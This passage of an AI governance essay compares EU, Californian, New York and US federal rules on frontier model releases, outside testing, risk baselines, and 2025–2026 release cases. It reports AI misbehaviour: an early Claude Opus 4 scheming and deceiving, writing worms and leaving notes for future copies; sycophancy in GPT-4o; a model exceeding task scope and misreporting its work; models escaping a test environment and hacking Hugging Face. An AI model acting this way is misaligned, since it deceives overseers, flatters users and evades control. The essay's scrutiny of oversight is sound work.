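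### Public rules

The EU, California and New York all leave the release decision with the developer, but differ in what it must disclose and what happens if it breaks the rules. The fourth rule in the table, from the US Office of Management and Budget, covers federal agencies that use AI.

| Question | EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | US memorandum M-25-21 |
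|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Published July 2025; Commission enforcement of the underlying duties set to begin 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed December 2025; due to take effect 1 January 2027 | Issued April 2025; agencies had a year to apply the safeguards |
| Who evaluates? | The developer and, with exceptions, independent outsiders | The developer | The developer | The agency, including a reviewer who did not help develop the system |
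| Who receives the findings? | The EU's AI Office | The public, in summary; a state office gets summaries on internal use | The public, in summary | Agency officials |
| Who decides? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The agency |
| Who may overrule? | The European Commission, which can restrict or recall a model | Nobody, though the state can seek fines | Nobody, though the state can seek fines | The agency's own leadership |
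| Must anyone write down reasons? | Yes, for going ahead | A summary of the risk assessment | Much as in California | Yes, for waiving a safeguard |
| Who reads them? | The AI Office, and the public in summary where necessary | The public | The public | The budget office, and the public in summary |

The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring a documented justification. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

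A developer that has signed must send the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report on each such model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must also describe how it reached its decision, including whether and how the findings of independent evaluators affected it. A developer that ignored those evaluators would have to either give an obviously weak account in this part of the report or lie to the regulator.

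A developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval, but under the AI Act the Commission can later order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than those GAO has over the Pentagon. How much they affect a release will depend on how quickly the AI Office reads the reports, since a recall does little good once someone has used the model to do serious damage.

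Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far they involved outside evaluators. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer can therefore break the law by ignoring its own published procedure, but not merely by releasing a model that its testers consider dangerous.

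So it matters which promises a company puts in the framework it publishes under the law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and the EU code. According to OpenAI (2026), the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in a separate document. Companies have a good reason to separate the documents, because a company that faced a fine for missing an ambitious goal would set easier goals. But the separation also means a state might be unable to enforce some of the most useful promises, such as a board's right to see internal criticism.

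The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California's law by banning large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The final law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's law, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although the order itself cannot repeal them.

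Memorandum M-25-21 has the clearest rule on overriding a safeguard. Before a federal agency uses AI for a high-impact purpose, such as deciding who receives a benefit, it must test the system, assess its effects and arrange human oversight. The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these safeguards for a particular system, but must find in writing, based on an assessment of that system's risks, that following the rule would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must track its waivers, report them to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary.

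Because the waiver is allowed on only two grounds, it is easier to audit than a general duty to give reasons. An official who writes only that the tests would be inconvenient has met neither ground. The weakness is that the chief AI officer works for the agency that wants to use the system and does not need the budget office's consent. A UK minister who overrules an official about spending also acts alone, but the official has already objected in writing.

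### The standing of outside testers

Outside testers mostly work by invitation. OpenAI promises to use them if it decides a model needs deeper testing and if suitable testers are available. Its Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for an opinion, which it considers alongside other evidence. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's hacking abilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

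Government testers are in a similar position. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the Commerce Department. Both were set up to test models by agreement with developers, with no legal right to inspect a model or block its release. Their staff can bring expertise that private testers lack, especially where the details of a weapon are classified. But developers have no general duty to respond to their findings, whereas the US Energy Secretary must reply publicly to the nuclear safety board.

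Suppose an outside tester finds that a new model can hide sabotage from the developer's monitoring software, and advises the company to wait a month before release. At OpenAI, the finding would go to the Safety Advisory Group if the group had asked for it, and the chief executive could still release the model that day. Anthropic's leaders could also release it that day, though they would normally have to address the finding in a Risk Report or a separate analysis. California's law would require the developer to disclose how far it had involved outside testers, but not that one had advised it to wait. Only the EU code would require the developer to explain what it had done with the tester's findings, and that explanation would go to the AI Office, not the tester.

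Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review of its reasoning. A reviewer must have experience in testing for dangerous abilities and must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue and reputation. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have close personal ties to Anthropic's staff. The reviewer receives a nearly complete Risk Report and comments in public on its evidence, reasoning and redactions. The reviewer must keep secrets such as the model's design confidential, but is otherwise free to criticise the company.

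This full review is compulsory only if two conditions hold. First, the report must cover a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or one that coincides with a doubling of the pace of AI progress plausibly caused by automated research. Second, Anthropic must have redacted so much of the report that a reader of the public version could not judge its conclusions. GovAI, a research organisation, calls the first condition a very high bar. The trust can ask for a review in other cases, which makes the arrangement more useful than these conditions suggest.

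The outside review also tends to come late. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has usually already decided. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust finish theirs. The policy does not require the company to reply to the reviewer's recommendations.

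OpenAI has tried a different arrangement, in which outside assessors work inside the company. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that test or study AI models, according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people there for four months. They will examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward its models for subverting their developers' intentions.
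- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will see unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and records of suspicious behaviour, and will talk to OpenAI's researchers. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

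The rule about interviews is more awkward. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its findings. The rule protects OpenAI from employees' careless remarks, but auditors can learn a great deal from talking to staff, as GAO did in the F-35 engine case.

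These terms are better than outside testers usually get, and Apollo's freedom to report a refusal should discourage OpenAI from refusing too often. But thezvi points out that on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. The November agreements give evaluators access to some of the same resources, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its White House Accord commitments and did not mention Altman's promise. This is only the first phase, so the assessments might still lead to fuller access.

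### Why developers keep the final say

Some of the developers' reasons are practical. A committee that could delay a release indefinitely would in effect decide whether the model is released, without having to weigh what customers or the company would lose. OpenAI also updates its models often and wants tests that can keep up. A chief executive who answers for the company's results, security and legal duties is in some ways a natural person to weigh a safety report against everything else.

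The companies also argue that the science is too young for outsiders to apply fixed standards. Google DeepMind warns that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing a Risk Report, and calls its own arrangement an experiment. Both are probably right, but subjective judgement is also a reason to want a second opinion, especially from someone who does not benefit from the release.

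Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to bring its own models' risks down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its main argument is that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Google DeepMind argues more narrowly that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

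This is a serious argument against a company promising to stop alone. Whether it is right depends on how far behind the other developers are, how much one company's pause would influence them, and how much safety research depends on having the most advanced model. But it does not justify giving the chief executive the last word within the company, because a board or a trust can also take competition into account. Anthropic requires approval from both when it relies heavily on a comparison with other developers. The argument also does not justify hiding that a company's own experts disagreed.

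Critics object that the evaluator, the decision-maker and often the auditor all work for the same company. Frontier Risk, for example, says Google DeepMind's framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Incentives are part of the problem. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The leaders who decide whether the monitoring is worth the money are also responsible for the company's costs and revenue.

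They also control the evaluators' jobs. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to a summary on an incident-tracking website, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Several teams may do the work just as well, and some may be closer to the people building the models. But no outside body has a right to examine the reorganisation the way GAO examined the cuts at DOT&E.

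Developers have some checks on their decisions. Kolter's committee has asked for delays, Anthropic's staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. That review is the closest to an audit. Like many GAO audits, it covers procedure and not whether the decisions were sound, but Anthropic chooses and pays the reviewer.

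Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Britain's offshore oil industry works in roughly this way. An operator writes the safety case for its platform and cannot start operating until the regulator accepts it. An AI regulator would need people who understood the models as well as the developers do, and it might take months to assess a model that will be out of date within a year. The regulator could also hold back useful models by mistake.

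Each company could make a much smaller change by publishing its safety experts' overall recommendation next to its leaders' decision and explaining any difference. This would take little time and not stop anyone from releasing a model. But it could make the experts more cautious about what they write, or tempt the leaders to settle disagreements with them in private beforehand. OpenAI could reduce both risks by having the Safety Advisory Group file its recommendation with the board's committee before the chief executive sees it.

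## What a new AI model should be compared with

A company that publishes its test results can still mislead readers through its choice of baseline. Beam, released in November 2026, is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam correctly answered 61 percent of questions on a test of practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. It came first among 13 open-weight models, but the runner-up scored 60.7 percent, so Beam added almost nothing to what its rivals could do. However, the test's developer, SecureBio, reports that the median expert biologist scores below 31 percent when answering questions from their own field. All 13 models scored at least 48 percent.

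Reflection AI compared Beam with the other models and rated its biological risk "Limited", meaning roughly that Beam does not materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. The rating may be correct, but a reader cannot learn from it whether Beam could help someone make a weapon.

### Five baselines

| Baseline | Question it helps to answer | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| People with ordinary tools, such as web search | How much does the model help? | People may already get the same help from another model |
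| The developer's previous model | What has changed since the last release? | A slow rise over many releases |
| A model already accepted as safe | Does the new model need a full assessment? | Mistakes in the original assessment |
| Rivals' released models | Does this release add to the danger? | All the models may be dangerous |
| A fixed limit set in advance | Does the model need stronger safeguards? | Holding it back may prevent little if similar models are available |

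"Ordinary tools" are becoming harder to define because most people who can search the web can now also ask an AI model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) handles this by choosing a date. A model crosses the policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline doesn't change as companies release new models.

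Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the EU code for general-purpose AI, developers define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A developer whose model reaches the top level therefore has to add a higher one. The developer must justify how it uses the levels, but it could keep raising a supposedly fixed limit while following this rule, much as a weapons programme can keep revising its cost baseline.

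### Measuring how much a model helps

To measure how much a model helps with a task, researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group does the task with ordinary tools, and the other does it with the same tools plus the model. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more skilled, so the difference in success estimates the model's effect. AI safety researchers usually call this effect "uplift", although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show.

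*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructions and had to choose their own materials. All participants could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could not use AI. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

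Five people in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with four in the AI group (5.2 percent). In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

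The trial's results are very uncertain because so few people finished. In an analysis chosen after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered that chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

In contrast to the laboratory trial, a study described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. A company could cite the laboratory trial to support a release, while a critic could oppose it by citing the computer study. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so they provide little evidence about a stronger model released today.

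In its own trial of Beam, Reflection AI used a rival open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the baseline. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Seventeen of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user earned about 85 percent of that group's points.

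Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. The many zeros support this, but nobody in the trial worked with web search alone, so the trial could not measure how much either model helped. Each group also had only ten people, and if one of the ten succeeds, the true success rate could still be above 40 percent.

### Judging only the added risk

Added risk, also called marginal risk, is how much a release adds to existing danger. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what people can already do cheaply with other tools. Suppose a would-be attacker can already download a model that scores 60 percent on the pathogen test. Withholding a second model with the same score would hardly slow the attacker down, but it would deprive researchers and hospitals of a useful tool.

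Thinking Machines, another AI company, used a more careful version of this argument for its open-weight model Inkling. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls a finding that a model does not advance the most dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, so the company did this itself and tested the result. The altered versions were still comparable with other open-weight models, and four outside organisations found no meaningful increase in risk.

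The risk a new model adds beyond existing models is a reasonable guide for a single release but a poor one for a series of releases. Thinking Machines released Inkling because it added no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Reflection AI then included Inkling among the models it compared with Beam, and Beam will presumably be included in the comparison for the next release. If all these models turn out to be dangerous, each developer could truthfully say that its own model added almost no risk. Standards can therefore fall across developers without anyone deciding to lower them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should base open-weight releases on demonstrated safety rather than precedent.

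Two models with equal scores may also carry different risks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's August 2025 tests of practical biological knowledge, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. OpenAI can monitor how people use a closed model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The fairer baseline was other open-weight models, and the leading ones performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b.

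A company deciding whether to hold back a model needs to know what holding it back would achieve, so it should estimate how much risk the model would add. It should report that estimate alongside a comparison with a fixed baseline.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a company allows each new model to be 5 percent riskier than the last, and every release uses the full allowance. After ten releases, the risk is 1.05<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.63, times the original.

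| Number of releases | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 5% | 165% |

Comparing each new model only with the previous one will show a 5 percent increase every time, and tests can easily miss a change that small. If half the people using the old model succeed at a dangerous task, a 5 percent increase raises the success rate to 52.5 percent. By the usual statistical standards, detecting this reliably would take more than 6,000 people in each group. A 63 percent increase would raise the rate to about 81 percent, and detecting that would take only a little over 30 people in each group.

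Comparing the new model with an old one therefore makes drift much easier to detect. A company could keep its original model and set a second limit relative to it, as Congress did for weapons costs. If no release could be more than 30 percent riskier than the original, the sixth would exceed that limit.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU code lets developers do less work on a new model if it is no more dangerous than one they can treat as safe. They have to show this separately for each type of risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

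The older model is a "safe reference model" if it meets these conditions:

- It was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer making the comparison knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. This is hard to achieve for a rival's closed model.
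- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it meets these:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks. The developer may disregard a negligible margin of error and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
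- It has no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

Developers must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in what they know about the reference model. If the new model qualifies, they can skip independent outside testing for that risk and need not give outside researchers free access after release. They may also be exempt from publishing a summary of their report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the report needs no routine six-monthly update. The AI Office still gets a report explaining how the model met the conditions.

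The rule sensibly spares developers from repeating a long assessment for a slightly cheaper version of the same model. But the developer makes the comparison, partly with what the European Commission calls "light-weight benchmarks", and a favourable result removes the need for outside testers, who might have disagreed. A model on sale before July 2025 can also serve as the reference even if it never went through the code's assessment.

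How well the rule prevents drift depends on whether a model that skipped some of the work can become the reference for the next one. The code does not address this directly, but the stricter reading, that it cannot, seems better. A new reference must have completed the full assessment, and the code elsewhere describes the skipped work as part of that assessment. Every new model would then be compared directly with a fully assessed model or one that predates the code. If a model that skipped some of the work could become a reference, a developer could build a chain of minor increases like the one in the table.

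If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time for a new model to go without outside tests once the reason for skipping them is gone, although the developer would have to act sooner if it found the new model's own risks unacceptable.

### When a rival has released a similar model

OpenAI added a clause in April 2025 that lets it adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this line. OpenAI set four conditions for using it:

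1. OpenAI rigorously confirms that the risks in the world have changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The public acknowledgement is valuable because OpenAI would have to override its requirements openly rather than relax them quietly. The other conditions are weaker. OpenAI decides whether the increase in risk is meaningful, and a company could call each of ten 5 percent increases too small to matter. If safeguards only have to be better than the rival's, the least careful developer sets the minimum for every developer with a similar clause.

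Anthropic had a similar escape clause even before it dropped its fixed limit in February 2026. An Anthropic author points out in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always warned in its policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The current policy also includes commitments that work in the opposite direction to OpenAI's clause. They are aimed at meeting Anthropic's stricter recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This could help developers raise their standards together, but Anthropic would need to know a lot about its rivals' safeguards to be confident. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change of policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that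 a company will not keep.

### Why scores from different tests do not compare

Test scores, like cost estimates, are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Beam's results show several ways in which a new model's score and a figure from an earlier report may not:

- **Test version.** Beam scored 52 percent on a virology test, but only on the 107 questions without images. The full test has 279 questions, so a rival's score on all of them would measure something else.
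- **Prompts.** The instructions for some multiple-choice tests showed the answer format with a dollar sign. Some models copied the sign into their answers, and the scoring software treated those answers as missing until Reflection AI corrected for it.
- **Tools and time.** In a test of designing DNA fragments, models could write and run code for up to two and a half hours. A model that had to answer at once would probably do worse. Beam passed 23 of 28 attempts, or 82 percent, but two more attempts had run out of time. Counting those as failures would lower the figure to 77 percent.
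- **Safeguards.** The pathogen test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that knows the answer but refuses to give it seems less capable than it is.

The last problem may also have affected the influenza trial. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65 percent of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36 percent. Beam's lower score in the trial could therefore partly reflect refusals, which a skilled user could remove with further training.

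Reflection AI avoided many of these problems by running all 13 models itself. It used each model's recommended settings and highest reasoning effort, and set the same limit on answer length for all of them. A developer that cannot rerun the older model should at least list the differences between the tests.

Studies with people are even harder to compare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70. It also lists the fourfold gain on computer tasks and the laboratory trial that found no significant effect. Readers cannot use these numbers to rank the models by danger, because the studies used different tasks and participants.

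### A completed comparison for an invented model

Suppose a company called Larkfield wants to release its fourth model, Larkfield 4. On 2 March an outside tester advises against release because attackers can get past the filter that blocks dangerous requests. Larkfield retrains the filter and decides on 30 March to release the model anyway. Its documented comparison might look like this:

| Item | Tester's finding, 2 March | Larkfield's finding, 30 March | Reason for the difference | Evidence |
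|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology test, safeguards off | 58% | 58% | None | Both used the same questions, prompts and tools |
| Same test, previous model | 55% | 55% | None | Larkfield reran the old model |
| Same test, Larkfield's first model | 41% | 41% | None | Larkfield reran the old model |
| Same test, rivals' open-weight models | Not tested | 57% and 60% | Larkfield added this baseline | Larkfield's own runs, same settings |
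| Help for beginners planning an experiment | Not tested | 1.3 times the success rate with web search alone (range 0.8 to 2.1) | New study | 120 people, too few to rule out a doubling |
| Attacks that got past the filter | 14 of 50 | 2 of 50 | Larkfield retrained the filter | The same 50 attacks, which Larkfield also used in the retraining |
| Fixed limit: above 50% on the virology test, the filter must stop 95% of attacks | Not met | Met on the old attacks | Retrained filter | No test with new attacks |
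| Overall recommendation | Do not release until outsiders have tested a better filter | Release on 13 April | Customers are waiting; the chief executive accepts the remaining risk | Signed decision |

Larkfield can fairly point out that one rival's model already scores higher and that anyone can download it. The table shows that Larkfield's new model scores 17 percentage points above its first, although Larkfield can also say that the increase over its previous model is only three points.

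Neither comparison addresses the tester's objection, which was about the filter. Larkfield's evidence about the filter is weak because Larkfield tested it with the same attacks it had been retrained on, and a real attacker would try new ones. Larkfield has two weeks before the release, so it could ask the tester to try 50 new attacks and postpone the release if more than two succeed.

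## AI releases that went against, ahead of or after evaluation

Larkfield is invented, and real AI developers publish much less about how they weighed a warning. No company in the cases below, from 2025 and 2026, is known to have released a model after an independent evaluator tested that same version and advised against releasing it, though this may have happened without being disclosed.

### Claude Opus 4

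Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it hired Apollo Research to test an early version for sabotage and deception. Apollo concluded that this version "schemes and deceives at such high rates" that nobody should deploy it. In some tests the model tried to write computer worms or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

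Anthropic reported the advice in the model's system card, a safety report it published on the day of release. It blamed most of the behaviour on a fault in the early version, which was far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. In many of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, which was bound to expose this fault. Anthropic trained the model further, and its own staff found the final version much better. In its summary of the results, Anthropic acknowledged "some concerning behaviors" but did not think they were major new risks, because the model had no coherent plans to deceive the company and generally preferred safe behaviour.

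Anthropic's release was probably not a departure from Apollo's advice, because Apollo had advised against releasing a different version of the model. But Apollo did not test the final version, so the evidence that the fault was gone came from Anthropic, which wanted to release the model. If the extra training had failed to fix the fault, Apollo's advice would still have applied and the release would have overridden it. A second round of tests by Apollo could have settled whether the training had worked.

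Anthropic also had not finished determining whether Opus 4 was capable enough to need ASL-3, the third of its safety levels, which requires stronger protection against theft of the model and against its use for weapons. It applied ASL-3 anyway as a precaution. Acting as if the result were bad is a sensible alternative to waiting when a company cannot finish a test, although the stricter filters block some legitimate users.

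Fortune (2025) contrasted Anthropic, which published a full report, with Google and OpenAI, which had recently been criticized for publishing theirs late or not at all. Anthropic has since corrected some figures in the card and listed the corrections. It had no legal duty at the time to publish Apollo's advice, and doing so led to headlines about a scheming model. Other companies may have concluded that it is easier to keep such advice private.

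### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, a fault researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic model can do harm, for example by encouraging someone who is delusional or about to do something reckless. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after it finished the release, and published a detailed explanation on 2 May.

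According to OpenAI, its automated tests had mostly looked good. The small number of people who tried the update in A/B tests, which compare users' reactions to different versions, also seemed to like it. But some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the good results outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

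The warning OpenAI overrode came informally from its own testers, not from an independent evaluation. The results that favoured release were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and good scores on other tests could not resolve the testers' doubts. Most people enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model may even do better in an A/B test of which model users like. If someone at OpenAI had needed to write down why the results outweighed the testers' warning, they might have noticed that none of the results measured what worried the testers.

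OpenAI could have spent a few days asking the testers what they meant and building a test for it, although vague unease is hard to act on and a company that paused for every tester's hunch would release very little. OpenAI's account is candid, but the company wrote it after the update had failed in public. If users had not complained, they would probably never have heard about the testers' doubts.

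OpenAI then promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely. In September 2026 it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of such problems. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of a task and the user's authorisation, or for how it reported its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at persisting with difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope, since a model that does not give up may also ignore limits the user has set.

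In its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI followed its own evaluation and gave up a model that was better in some respects, so this was not a departure. Jain gave no figures in the statement, so readers could not tell how far the model had fallen short or what a later version would have to score.

### Late documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free on 25 March 2025. It published nothing about safety testing at the time, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a model card, its name for a safety report, because the release was experimental. Google said it had already run safety tests.

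Google and other developers had promised at a White House meeting in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models, and they made similar promises at an international summit in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that the missing model card appeared to break those promises. Google published a six-page card in April and told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its promises was "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card's safety information "meager". Google published a longer report in late June.

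In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its pledge. According to Fortune (2025), they asked it to define deployment clearly, so that it could not avoid its commitments by calling a public release experimental. The timing of a safety report matters even if, as Google's defenders can argue, a promise to report publicly on a model sets no deadline. People need the report most when they are deciding whether to use the model, and Google had offered this one to all its free users within days.

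Google released the model before publishing the evidence. No departure from an evaluation is visible, and the late card doesn't amount to an omission, since Google's decision-makers may have read every test result. An outsider can't tell from the short card or the dispute about it whether the evaluators endorsed the release without reservation or asked for another month.

That spring, Meta also published a model card for Llama 4 that was about as brief as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. That argument has some merit, since a weaker model is less likely to add new dangers. But a developer that relies on the EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule still has to explain the comparison to the regulator.

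### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed rule

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had left out safeguards that its framework requires for GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework calls for protections in case a model with High cyber abilities goes wrong by itself, for example by deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI replied that it needed these protections only if the model also had long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without supervision. OpenAI had no definitive test for this ability, but it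 said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

If OpenAI's reading is right, it followed both its rules and its advisers. Even if the Midas Project is right that OpenAI broke one of its rules, OpenAI did not depart from an evaluation, since no evaluator is known to have objected. I think the complaint exposes two weaknesses either way. OpenAI clarified the rule in the same report that announced the release, which is a little like revising a cost baseline after the cost has gone up. It also treated a lack of definitive evidence as a reason for caution about cyberattacks but not about autonomy. Indirect tests may have shown that the model was far below the level of autonomy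 that mattered, but then OpenAI should have explained why those tests were good enough.

The complaint has led to no known fine or ruling under California's SB 53. The state sued OpenAI over unsafe testing on 16 November 2026, but it relied instead on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

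In September the Midas Project made further complaints, which the Romanian outlet Capital covered in *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. The governance framework OpenAI published in May provides for a risk level from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project could not find these levels in the system cards for a GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no separate assessment for loss of control.

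This complaint is much easier to check than the first, because a reader only has to look for the levels in the cards. If the levels are missing, OpenAI may still have assigned them privately, but nobody outside the company could compare a model's rating for loss of control with the decision to release it.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI responded with a series of pauses. Some affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

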